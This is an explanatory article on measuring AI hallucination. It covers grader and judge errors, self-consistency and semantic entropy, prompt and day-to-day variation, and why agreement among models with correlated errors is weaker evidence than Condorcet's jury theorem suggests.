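When errors are this rare, the grader's own mistakes matter a lot. Suppose 0.6% of a model's claims are wrong, and the grader catches half of them but also flags 0.5% of the correct claims. The measured error rate would be 0.8%, and most of the flagged claims would be correct. If the next model halved the true rate to 0.3%, the measured rate would only fall to about 0.65%. Correcting for this requires an audit sample.

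OpenAI reported later gains as relative reductions. Claimer's *Public evidence library*, a collection of sourced claims, records that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Without the starting rates, a reader can't tell whether errors fell from 20% to about 10% or from 2% to about 1%. If the flagged conversations came from the older model, they over-represent its particular weaknesses, so a different model of equal accuracy would probably do better on them.

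A model's score also depends on the settings used for the test. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra includes a disclaimer that its evaluation scores are "the maximum at any effort", Fortune (2026) reported. Effort is how much reasoning the model does before it answers. On HalluHard's legal questions, GPT-5.2 had a hallucination rate of 46.4% with no reasoning and 25.7% at high effort, so a maximum score can overstate how accurate a model is for people who mostly use it at lower effort. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune that Astra's system card, the document in which OpenAI describes its tests, doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran them.

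### The same judge with and without the answer

All these graders have documents to read. Han and colleagues measured how much such documents help a judge, and how well a judge does with neither documents nor a reference answer. They used 755 questions about solar cells, with reference answers computed from device records. The questions range from the efficiency reported in a single paper to medians and trends across hundreds of papers.

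The small model Qwen3-14B answered every question under six arrangements, producing the 4,530 answers. In one it answered without retrieved material, in four it received passages found by different kinds of text search, and in the last it could also query the database of device records. Three judges, who weren't told which arrangement had produced an answer, each graded every answer three times: once with the reference, once with the retrieved material and once with only the question and answer.

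Simple agreement with the truth is misleading here because only 20.4% of the answers were correct, so a judge that rejected every answer would agree 79.6% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is (p − e)/(1 − e), where p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the judge accepts answers and how often answers are correct. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a judge that does no better than chance.

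Given only the question and answer, Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with the truth 84.9% of the time and accepted 23.0% of the answers. By chance, it would accept a correct answer in 0.230 × 0.204 of cases and reject a wrong one in 0.770 × 0.796, for a total agreement of 0.66. Kappa is therefore (0.849 − 0.66)/(1 − 0.66), or about 0.56, which means the judge covered only a little over half the distance from chance to perfect agreement.

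| Judge | Given | Agreement | Kappa | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Reference | 99.4% | 0.982 | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved material | 86.1% | 0.576 | 8.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Question and answer only | 84.9% | 0.557 | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | Reference | 88.4% | 0.673 | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | Retrieved material | 67.7% | 0.226 | 30.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | Question and answer only | 55.2% | 0.087 | 45.7% |
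| Qwen3-8B | Reference | 85.0% | 0.621 | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Retrieved material | 70.5% | 0.248 | 25.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Question and answer only | 49.2% | 0.112 | 58.0% |

The retrieved material hardly helped Opus. It received at most eight passages per question, too few to establish a median over hundreds of papers. On comparisons between materials and on trends over time, Opus's kappa was at most 0.09 without the reference and at least 0.90 with it.

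Even with the retrieved passages, Opus accepted 30% of the wrong answers to questions about a single paper, which should be easier. A solar-cell paper often reports several devices, including the best one and some made only for comparison, so a wrong answer can give the efficiency of another device in the right paper.

When given only the question and answer, Opus accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers from the system that could query the database, compared with 6% to 11% of those from the text-search systems. It therefore estimated the database system's accuracy at 66.4%, when the true figure was 52.6%. About 170 of the roughly 400 wrong answers that Opus accepted came from this system. A judge can thus exaggerate the best system's lead by accepting more of its wrong answers.

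When Opus could also see the queries and their results, it accepted 26.0% of these wrong answers. It found some of the bugs, such as a query that computed a mean instead of a median and one that mixed lead-free tin cells with cells containing lead. When it was given the reference answer, it accepted 0.8%.

The judges also ranked the six systems, which form 15 pairs. Opus ordered every pair correctly with the reference, got one wrong with the retrieved material, and got two wrong with only the question and answer. Qwen3-14B got two, five and seven pairs wrong under the same three conditions. A random order would get 7.5 wrong on average. With only the question and answer, both Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B put the system that answered from memory in first place.

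The reference answers also have faults. Han and colleagues found 13 suspicious records, at least seven of them from papers on cells designed for dim indoor light, which can show higher efficiencies than cells in standard sunlight. Six of the 755 answers depended on such records. Leaving those questions out changed kappa by at most 0.005, so they don't explain the gap between the conditions. The study is also limited to answers from one small model about one field. Judges may do better on facts that appear often in their training text.

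### Familiar falsehoods and the opinions of others

In the memory-only case, Qwen3-14B graded answers it had produced itself from memory, and it accepted 67.9% of the wrong ones. Qwen3-8B, a smaller model from the same family, accepted 91.3% of them. These results are consistent with a judge finding its own family's mistakes plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause, and Qwen3-8B was the more lenient judge overall.

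Kim and colleagues found that a judge that has itself learned a falsehood also rejects the correct answer. Using several judges helps only if some of them have not learned the same falsehood.

*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* tested how well model judges distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Four small open models rated both kinds of answers on a scale from 1 to 5, using 1,500 benchmark questions with known answers, some of them about common misconceptions. The judges gave a 4 or 5 to 73.3% of correct answers when they could not see the reference answer, and to 97.5% when they could. With the reference answer, the average gap between the ratings of correct and incorrect answers grew from 1.59 points to 3.30.

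The study also tested whether other people's opinions affect a judge. A model answered a question, saw the views of six named people, and then answered again. When all six gave the same wrong answer on TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common false beliefs, the average estimated probability that the model's new answer endorsed that wrong answer was 32.6%. When the model answered twice without seeing any views, the figure was 14.2%. Six correct views lowered it only to 9.0%.

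Judges then rated the new answer twice, once with the six views visible and once without. The answer was the same both times, so any change in the rating came from the judge. Mistral-7B tended to give higher ratings when the six people were right and lower ones when they were wrong. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the opposite, and Qwen2.5-7B hardly changed on this benchmark.

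This doesn't show that judges generally side with the majority, because the analysis didn't record whether each answer agreed with the six views. Earlier work cited in the same paper, though, found that majority opinions can raise judges' scores for incorrect mathematical solutions. Either way, a tester who shows the judge one system's discussion but hides another's may measure the judge's reaction to the discussion instead of a difference in accuracy. The tester can detect that reaction by first having the judge rate every answer without the discussion.

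## What a model's agreement with itself shows

Asking a model the same question several times and comparing its answers requires neither documents nor a judge that knows the facts. The idea is that the model will keep giving the same answer if it has learned the fact, but its answers will vary if it is making them up.

### Measuring scatter

Two methods made this idea popular. One of them, SelfCheckGPT (2023), checks long answers by having the model answer the same prompt several more times and comparing each sentence of the original answer with the new ones. If the original gives a politician's birthplace as Leeds and the other answers give five different towns, the birthplace is probably made up.

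Semantic entropy, which also dates from 2023 and reached the journal *Nature* in 2024, is easiest to follow with short answers. It groups the samples by meaning, so "Leeds" and "She was born in Leeds" count as the same answer. Two samples belong in one group if each implies the other, which a language model usually decides. The method then measures how widely the samples are spread over the groups. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the samples in each group, the entropy is

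H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Suppose ten samples split into groups of five, three and two. The entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.737 + 0.2 × 2.322, or about 1.49 bits. Ten identical samples have zero entropy because they form one group with a share of 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero. Ten different answers have the maximum entropy of 3.32 bits.

Self-consistency, the share of samples that give the most frequent answer, is a simpler measure. It is 50% for the 5-3-2 split. It would also be 50% if the other five samples all differed from one another, although the entropy would rise to 2.16 bits.

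If the question has only one right answer, the 5-3-2 split proves that at least five of the ten samples are wrong, because at most one group can be right. It doesn't show which group, if any, is right, and it could be the group of two. The share of right samples can't be higher than the self-consistency, so if no answer reaches half, a tester can tell without a reference answer that most samples are wrong. With ten identical samples, however, the upper limit is 100%, and the agreement shows only that the model answers consistently, since all ten could be right or all ten wrong.

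Scatter isn't always a sign of error either, since a model asked to name a moon of Jupiter could name a different one each time and always be right. The amount of scatter also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. At a temperature of zero, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, even when it is wrong. Self-consistency figures are therefore comparable only if the testers used the same temperature.

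### Errors that repeat

A self-consistent error is a wrong answer that a model gives every time. To find such errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took each model's answer to a question at temperature zero and sampled 15 more at 0.5. They counted a wrong answer as self-consistent only if all 16 answers had the same meaning.

The team counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors in nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, using trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Suppose a small model makes 60 inconsistent and 20 self-consistent errors on a test, while a large one makes 20 of each. The large model is more accurate, but repeated sampling misses half of its errors, compared with a quarter of the small model's.

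Tan and colleagues then tested how well four kinds of detector could tell wrong answers from right ones. Each score below is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each range covers four models and two sets of questions.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
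| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability the model gave to the words of its answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| The model's own verdict on its answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Semantic entropy fails on self-consistent errors almost by definition, because an error that appears in every sample has an entropy of zero, and no correct answer can score lower. The results in the other rows are more informative because those detectors don't compare samples. They also did worse on self-consistent errors, which suggests that a consistent error resembles a consistent correct answer inside the model too.

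The classifier did best, but it needs reference answers for training because it learns from answers already marked right or wrong. The scores in the table come from classifiers trained on one set of questions and tested on the other. Adding the internal states of a second model improved these scores.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier and have at most 72 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It is not known whether self-consistent errors are still as common in the much stronger models of 2026.

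### How often high agreement is wrong

Some systems accept an answer automatically if enough samples agree on it. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) audits how often such answers are wrong. As a course assignment, 53 graduate students in computer science tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. They drew 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1, for a total of 265,000. Half of the samples were answers to graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, which have four options each. The rest were answers to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

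Ding compared a model's self-consistency on each question with whether its most frequent answer was right. The rank correlation between the two, where 0 means no relation, ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark. Answers with higher agreement were more likely to be right, but the relation was weak.

The link between a model's agreement with itself and its accuracy was stronger in mathematics than in science for every model and prompt. One likely reason is that the mathematics questions had a thousand possible answers, so samples rarely agreed by chance. The science questions had only four options, and a model can also agree with itself because it tends to pick the option in a certain position. Ding shuffled the options and found that this tendency caused part of the agreement on the science questions.

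The next table gives science results from two comparisons. The two rows in each comparison use the same questions. Each entry is one student's 50 samples for one question.

| Comparison | Model | Average self-consistency | Entries with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those | Most frequent answer right, all entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two prompts | GPT-4.1 mini | 80% | 59% | 39% | 52% |
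| Two prompts | GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 79% | 59% | 28% | 58% |
| Two models | GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 62% | 36% | 52% |
| Two models | GPT-4.1 | 89% | 77% | 48% | 48% |

GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement on 77% of the science entries, and its most frequent answer was wrong in 48% of those, so about 37% of all the science entries were highly consistent and wrong. Its self-consistency averaged 89%, 41 points higher than its majority-vote accuracy. Ranking the two models by self-consistency would have put GPT-4.1 first, although mini was right slightly more often.

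Telling mini to reason step by step hardly changed its agreement with itself, but the error rate among its high-agreement entries fell from 39% to 28%. Measuring agreement alone would have missed this improvement. The accuracy of the most frequent answer rose from an estimated 52% to 58%, but the margin of error for this increase just includes zero. The evidence is stronger for individual samples, whose accuracy rose by 6.7 points.

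GPT-4.1 also repeated many of its errors when the prompt was worded differently. The students wrote their own prompts, and on 28% of the science questions, every student who tested GPT-4.1 found its answers highly consistent and mostly or entirely wrong. This is a modest check, since only two or three students tested a typical question and they may have shared code.

The students didn't record when they ran the tests or which version of each model they used. In May 2026, Ding repeated the comparison between GPT-4.1 and mini with recorded versions, on 48 science questions with 20 samples each. Average self-consistency was again 89% for GPT-4.1 and 82% for mini, and both were right on 48% of the questions. An unrecorded change of version therefore probably doesn't explain the original result. But GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and the 48% error rate shouldn't be applied to today's models, which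 are much stronger and often reason at length before they answer.

Ding still finds agreement useful for deciding which questions deserve more computing time. It worked less well for choosing between models, and a system that used it this way was a worse option than sending every question to mini. Asking the model how confident it was didn't clearly work better than counting how many of its samples agreed, although that test covered only 50 science questions.

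### Changing the prompt

Repeating a prompt word for word can miss instability, because a model may consistently give one answer to one wording and a different answer to another. Ganesh and colleagues call this prompt multiplicity. They varied the form of multiple-choice questions, for example by shuffling the options, and calculated the chance that two randomly chosen versions would get the same answer. They treated an answer as stable if that chance was at least 0.8. With ten versions, at least nine answers would have to match.

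The models tested had similar accuracy, about 25% to 30%, on TruthfulQA and on Med-HALT, a set of medical questions. Their errors were mostly stable on TruthfulQA but tended to change with the prompt on Med-HALT. Bloom-7.1B, for example, changed its answer between prompts on 18% of the TruthfulQA questions and 56% of the Med-HALT questions. Its accuracy on Med-HALT still varied by only about half a point, because when a new prompt made it get some questions wrong, it got about as many others right.

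The kinds of questions in the benchmarks may explain the contrast. The false beliefs that TruthfulQA tests probably appear many times in a model's training text. A model is more likely to guess when the question is about a rare medical detail.

One Med-HALT question describes a pregnant woman with a fever and joint pain whose doctors are testing for Lyme disease. Llama3-8B chose different drugs depending on the order of the options. The version trained to follow instructions always chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. An ordinary benchmark would give both models the same mark. A doctor who asked twice, changing the order of the options, might notice that something was wrong with the first model's answer but would get no such warning from the second.

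Right answers can be unstable too. Only 15% to 20% of the answers on these two benchmarks were both right and stable, so part of the measured accuracy depended on which version of the prompt the tester used. Letting a model retrieve documents reduced errors overall but added a new source of instability, because changing the prompt could change which documents the search returned. Many of the models in this study are small, and some date from 2021 and 2022, so the contrast between the two benchmarks is more useful than the exact percentages.

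### Asking again the next day

People who use a chatbot over several weeks can get different answers for other reasons. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers ten weeks in which Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day. Its staff marked the responses to 22 questions, some on simple facts and some on contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support, and published their own benchmark answers. They counted a chatbot as consistent if its answer stayed materially the same over time and when they asked the question in different ways.

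The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and Full Fact found clear failures of consistency in only a handful of cases. In one of these, a chatbot stopped giving a coherent answer. Chatbots also sometimes presented old information as current, and several gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied in all four nations. A test of consistency alone could easily have missed these faults, because a chatbot can repeat them in the same way every day.

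A change from one day to the next is also harder to interpret than variation among samples drawn at the same time. The developer may have updated the model, the chatbot may have found a different web page, or the right answer may have changed. If a benefit rate goes up in April, a chatbot that gives the March figure all year is consistent but wrong from April onward. Full Fact scores timeliness separately from consistency, which helps to tell these cases apart.

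### Getting easy questions right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026, gives credit for consistency only when the answers are also right. It has 544 prompts that most people would find easy. In one, the model has to name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign, and the reference answer is "green; yellow; white; blue; blue".

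The prompts come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a model earns credit for a family only if it answers each prompt correctly on all four attempts, for 16 right answers out of 16.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% of single attempts correct and full marks on 92.4% of the families. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%. The top five models all solved every family at least once, so they lost marks by failing to repeat a success or to extend it to a close variant.

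Astra's two figures together also show that its errors are concentrated in a few families. If each answer had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, the chance of 16 right answers in a row would be 0.978¹⁶, or about 70%. The actual figure was much higher, so most families must have had no errors.

These scores are weak evidence of how often models get easy questions wrong in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, so the exam is mostly not a test of factual knowledge. The exam also doesn't show that people would do better under the same rule. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which is below the leading models.

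### Which of these measures need reference answers

A tester can calculate self-consistency, semantic entropy, the share of answers that change with the prompt, and consistency from day to day without knowing any right answers. The tester does need reference answers to tell whether an answer that changed between days was a correction or a new mistake, and to identify which stable answers are wrong when counting self-consistent errors. Humanity's First Exam needs reference answers for every prompt. Without them, a tester could still compare a model's repeated attempts at one prompt, but couldn't simply compare answers across a family of variants, because the variants may have different right answers. Where logic fixes how the answers must relate, the tester can look for contradictions between related claims instead.

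Estimating an error rate from self-consistency also requires references or labels that cover the model and prompt being evaluated. In Ding's audit, an error rate measured on mini's high-agreement answers would have been misleading once the prompt told the model to reason step by step.

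## The argument from agreement between models to correctness

If a model has learned a falsehood, asking it again will usually produce the same falsehood, but a different company's model may know better. So when four models from four companies all date a battle to 1645, most people would take 1645 to be right. The argument behind that inference has three premises:

1. Each model is right more often than not.
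2. Given the truth, the models' errors are independent, so learning that one model is wrong on a question makes it no more likely that another is wrong too.
3. Wrong answers scatter over many options, while right answers all match.

If these premises hold, an answer that several models share is very probably right. The reasoning is valid, so the value of a consensus depends on how closely the premises hold for language models.

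### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the mathematics behind this argument in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* presents his theorem for a choice between two options, one of which is correct. Suppose every voter has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Then a larger group (of odd size, to avoid ties) is more likely to reach a correct majority, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

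If three independent models are each right 80% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.8³, or 51.2%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 38.4%. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. For any accuracy p, the majority of three is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. At 80% accuracy, the majority of five independent models would be right 94.2% of the time, and the majority of nine would be right 98.0% of the time.

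A unanimous vote is even stronger evidence. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives the probability that K independent advisers who all agree are right as 1/(1 + (q/p)ᴷ), where p is each adviser's probability of being right and q is 1 − p. For three models that are each right 80% of the time, this is 98.5%.

Most factual questions have more than two possible answers, which strengthens the argument because two models can then be wrong in different ways. Two independent models that are each 80% accurate are both wrong on 4% of questions. On yes-or-no questions, their wrong answers always match, so 94% of the answers they agree on are correct. With four options and wrong answers spread evenly over the three incorrect ones, the models give the same wrong answer in only a third of the cases where both are wrong, and the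 share of agreed answers that are correct rises to 98%.

With many options, the most common answer can be reliable even if each model is right less than half the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a result by List and Goodin that only requires each voter to be more likely to choose the right answer than any particular wrong one. If every model picks the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong ones 20% of the time, the most common answer in a very large independent panel will almost certainly be right. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) argues for consensus on these grounds, saying that models trained separately tend to make different mistakes, so only the correct answer collects many votes.

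### Questions that most models get wrong

A model with 80% average accuracy is more likely to be right on some questions than on others. In an invented test of 100 yes-or-no questions, each model is right 95% of the time on 80 ordinary questions and 20% of the time on 20 misleading ones, which averages to 80%. The table shows the results of a majority vote, assuming that the models err independently on each question.

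| Models voting | Right on ordinary questions | Right on misleading questions | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 20.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 10.4% | 81.5% |
| 9 | 100.0% | 2.0% | 80.4% |

By Condorcet's theorem, a majority vote of nine independent voters who are each 80% accurate would be correct 98.0% of the time. Here nine voters do worse than three, because accuracy on the ordinary questions can barely rise any further, while accuracy on the misleading ones keeps falling. With an unlimited number of voters, overall accuracy would fall back to 80%.

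*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found a similar split in repeated votes from one judge, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. The judge decided nine times whether a coding agent's work met each item on a checklist. On 80.2% of the items it was usually right, and voting raised its accuracy to nearly 100%. On the other 19.8% it was usually wrong, and accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to 4.4% with five and 0% with nine. The 0% is true by definition, since this group consists of the items on which most of the nine votes were wrong. But even a single vote on these items was wrong about nine times in ten, much more often than a coin flip would be.

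Average accuracy can also rise while accuracy on most questions falls. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), majority voting over repeated samples raised a small Qwen model's average accuracy on 198 hard science problems from 34.2% to 36.9%, and a small Llama model's from 27.3% to 31.3%. Yet it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the problems for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. On a few problems, that chance rose by as much as 70 points, enough to outweigh many smaller losses.

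*Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) assigns each question a "deceptiveness", and its simulations show that this number determines a very large panel's accuracy on that question. In some sets, almost every question is deceptive. In *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026), Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues tested five open models on a small set of yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found an accuracy of 5.7%, where guessing would score 50%. The exam's makers had screened out questions that leading models could already answer, so a low score was expected. Reversing every answer would have scored about 94%, but nobody could have known to do that without the reference answers.

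### Why models' errors are not independent

Two models can answer without any contact and still make the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against confusing independence in the sense of not influencing one another with independence in the sense of having uncorrelated errors. Jurors who vote in secret don't influence one another, but if they all heard the same lying witness, their errors will be correlated.

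Language models have many such common causes. Developers train them on largely the same web pages, books and encyclopedias, so an error in a widely copied article can reach all of them. Developers also use similar methods to teach them which answers people prefer. Some train a new model on an existing model's answers, a practice called distillation, which can pass on the existing model's mistakes. Others adapt an existing model for a new purpose. Kim and colleagues found that a Llama model for text and a related one that also handles images gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong.

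Choosing models from different companies doesn't rule out a common cause for their agreement. In the same data, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

Shared facts don't explain all of the agreement between models either. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and had them choose A, B, C or D for each. No choice was correct, yet some pairs of models agreed well beyond chance, with a kappa of up to 0.35. Since kappa accounts for how often each model picks each letter, a shared tendency to pick one letter can't explain this. The models must have been responding to the strings in similar ways, perhaps by picking a letter that appeared in them. It is less clear whether the same tendencies affect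 answers to factual questions.

Errors also cluster on questions that are hard for every model. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) rates questions by how easy they are, from those every model gets right to those on which every model has 50% accuracy. Accuracy here never falls below one half, so a large enough panel would still get nearly every question right. Misleading questions harm the panel more than hard ones because they push accuracy below one half.

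The invented test shows why it is so hard to satisfy the competence and independence premises together. Over all 100 questions, the models are competent, but their errors are correlated because both tend to miss the 20 misleading questions. On those 20 alone, their errors are independent, but the models are no longer competent. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this a fundamental tension in jury theorems. It describes a revised theorem that allows for misleading circumstances. Under this theorem, even an unlimited group is right only as often as the circumstances favour the truth, except that it is right half the time when they favour neither side. In the invented test, that limit is the 80% found above.

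### When wrong answers converge

Many people believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A model that gets the capital wrong is therefore much more likely to answer Sydney than Perth or Hobart. Liu calls such an answer an attractor.

Two independent models that are each 80% accurate on four-option questions are both wrong on 4% of questions. If their errors are spread evenly over the wrong options, they give the same wrong answer on only 1.3% of questions, and 98% of the answers they agree on are right. If each model instead picks the same wrong option, the attractor, in 90% of its errors, they give the same wrong answer on about 3.3% of questions, and the share of agreed answers that are right falls to 95%. That is close to the 94% for yes-or-no questions, so most of the benefit of having extra options is lost.

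*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Models that failed a question usually chose the same wrong option, and the paper attributes the poor result of voting to these shared errors. Unequal ability may also have contributed, because Condorcet's theorem assumes equally accurate voters, and here weaker models could outvote the best one.

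### How correlation changes what agreement means

The error correlation can be used to calculate how often two models are wrong together. For each question, let E₁ be 1 if the first model is wrong and 0 if it is right, and define E₂ in the same way for the second. The averages of E₁ and E₂ are the models' error rates, p₁ and p₂. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both models are wrong, so its average is the probability that both err.

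The covariance of E₁ and E₂ is that probability minus p₁p₂, the figure for independent errors. The correlation r is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and a quantity that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. In the invented test with misleading questions, both models are wrong on 13% of questions (0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.13). Since p₁p₂ is 0.04 and the square root is 0.16, r is (0.13 − 0.04)/0.16, or about 0.56, all of which comes from the mix of questions.

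Now take any two models that are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions.

| Error correlation | Both right | Both wrong | Agree | Agreed answers that are right | One model's errors that the other exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 4% | 68% | 94.1% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 12% | 84% | 85.7% | 40% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 100% | 80.0% | 0% |

Agreement rises from 68% to 100% down the table, although neither model becomes more accurate, and the answers they agree on become less likely to be right. At a correlation of 1, an agreed answer is only as reliable as an answer from one model. A tester who saw only the 84% agreement in the middle row could easily mistake the models for two independent ones that were each right about 91% of the time. Those models would also agree on 84% of questions, but 99% of their agreed answers would be right.

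The two models' error rates limit how often both can be wrong. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of models that are wrong 10% and 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, both models are wrong on 0.5% of claims. If the better model errs only where the other does, both are wrong on 5%, which is the maximum because the better model makes no other errors. The correlation between their errors is then only about 0.69, because it can reach 1 only when the error rates are equal.

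Choosing a less correlated partner doesn't always reduce the number of joint errors. Suppose a model with a 20% error rate is paired with an equally accurate one, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. By the formula, both will be wrong on 12% of questions. If a partner that errs 35% of the time replaces the second model and the correlation falls to 0.3, the joint error rate rises to 12.7%. The new partner's errors are less correlated with the first model's, but there are enough more of them that the overlap grows.

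### How many independent votes a panel is worth

A similar calculation applies to larger panels. Suppose k models have the same error rate p, and every pair has the same error correlation r. If errors are independent and the panel is large, the share of models that are wrong stays close to p on most questions. If errors are strongly correlated, the share is usually close to 0 or 1. Its variance measures how much it changes from question to question.

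The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus all the covariances. Each model contributes p(1 − p), and each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs contributes r × p(1 − p). Dividing by k² turns the sum into a share, with variance

p(1 − p) × (1 + (k − 1)r)/k

For n independent voters, the variance would be p(1 − p)/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

n = k/(1 + (k − 1)r)

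With a correlation of r = 0.5, three models are worth 1.5 independent votes, nine are worth 1.8, and no number of models is worth more than 2. In general, the limit is 1/r. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine judges from seven model families. Their average correlation was 0.391, so the panel was worth 2.18 votes, and adding similar judges could not have raised that above about 2.6. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) points out that even at r = 0.1, a thousand members are worth only about ten independent voters.

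The effective number measures how much the vote share varies, not how often the majority is right. Compare two invented panels answering yes-or-no questions. In the first, every model is certain to be right on half the questions and has a 60% chance of being right on the rest. In the second, every model has an 86.7% chance on nine tenths of the questions and a 20% chance on the remaining tenth. Both panels have an average accuracy of 80% and a correlation of 0.25, so the effective number cannot exceed four votes in either. But with unlimited models, the first panel's majority would get every question right, while the second's would get a tenth of them wrong. Aksu proves more generally that if shared circumstances never push accuracy below one half, correlation only slows the majority's progress towards the truth, but if they sometimes do, the majority gets those questions wrong however large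 the panel becomes.

*Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of share-trading advice from three models, notes that even with only three voters, the majority's accuracy depends partly on how often all three are right at once, which correlations between pairs don't determine.

Estimating a large panel's accuracy therefore requires an assumption about how errors cluster. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, assumed that a hidden factor shifts every model's judgment of a case in the same direction. For most of the range of correlations they measured between open models from different families, they found that a majority vote of unlimited models, each 80% accurate, would still be wrong on about 4% to 18% of cases, or 21% to 90% of a single model's error rate. Under Condorcet's theorem, which assumes independent errors, the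 error rate would be zero.

Panels that give scores instead of votes have the same weakness. Suppose an answer deserves 60 out of 100, every judge adds 8 points because the answer sounds confident, and each judge also makes an independent random error of typically 10 points. Averaging the scores of 25 judges shrinks the random error to about 2 points, because averaging divides it by the square root of the number of judges. The 8 points remain in the average because they are in every score. As more judges are added, the panel's score therefore tends to get closer to 68 rather than 60.

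*Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) also covers judges who share a bias only partly. A panel of twelve judges whose biases are correlated at 0.9 is almost as biased as one judge, because it removes bias only about as well as 1.1 independent judges would. Its scores are still much steadier, with random error 29% of one judge's.

### Unanimous, split and conflicting answers

*Too good to be true* (Gunn et al., 2016) showed that additional agreement can make a conclusion less likely once a shared failure is possible, even though people usually find a unanimous panel more convincing than a divided one. The paper's example is a police identity parade. In an unbiased parade, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. But 1% of parades are biased, for instance because the suspect looks conspicuous, and in those every witness has a 90% chance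 of picking the suspect, guilty or not.

If the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent beforehand, three unanimous witnesses raise the probability of guilt to about 94%, but ten raise it to only 59%. Ten honest witnesses with such poor memories would hardly ever all identify the culprit, so a biased identity parade becomes the likelier explanation, and identifications from a biased parade are not evidence of guilt.

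Language models would show the same reversal only if they agreed on a falsehood more reliably than on the truth. This is unlikely for well-known facts, which nearly every strong model gets right, but more plausible for obscure questions that individual models often get wrong. If twenty models give the same answer to such a question, there is a serious possibility that they are repeating a widely copied mistake.

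A split vote, however, may not be a reason to distrust the majority. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that among 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, at least two will take each side on about 61% of yes-or-no questions, although the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time. The majority is less reliable when the vote is close. With 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, it is right 93.8% of the time overall but 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6.

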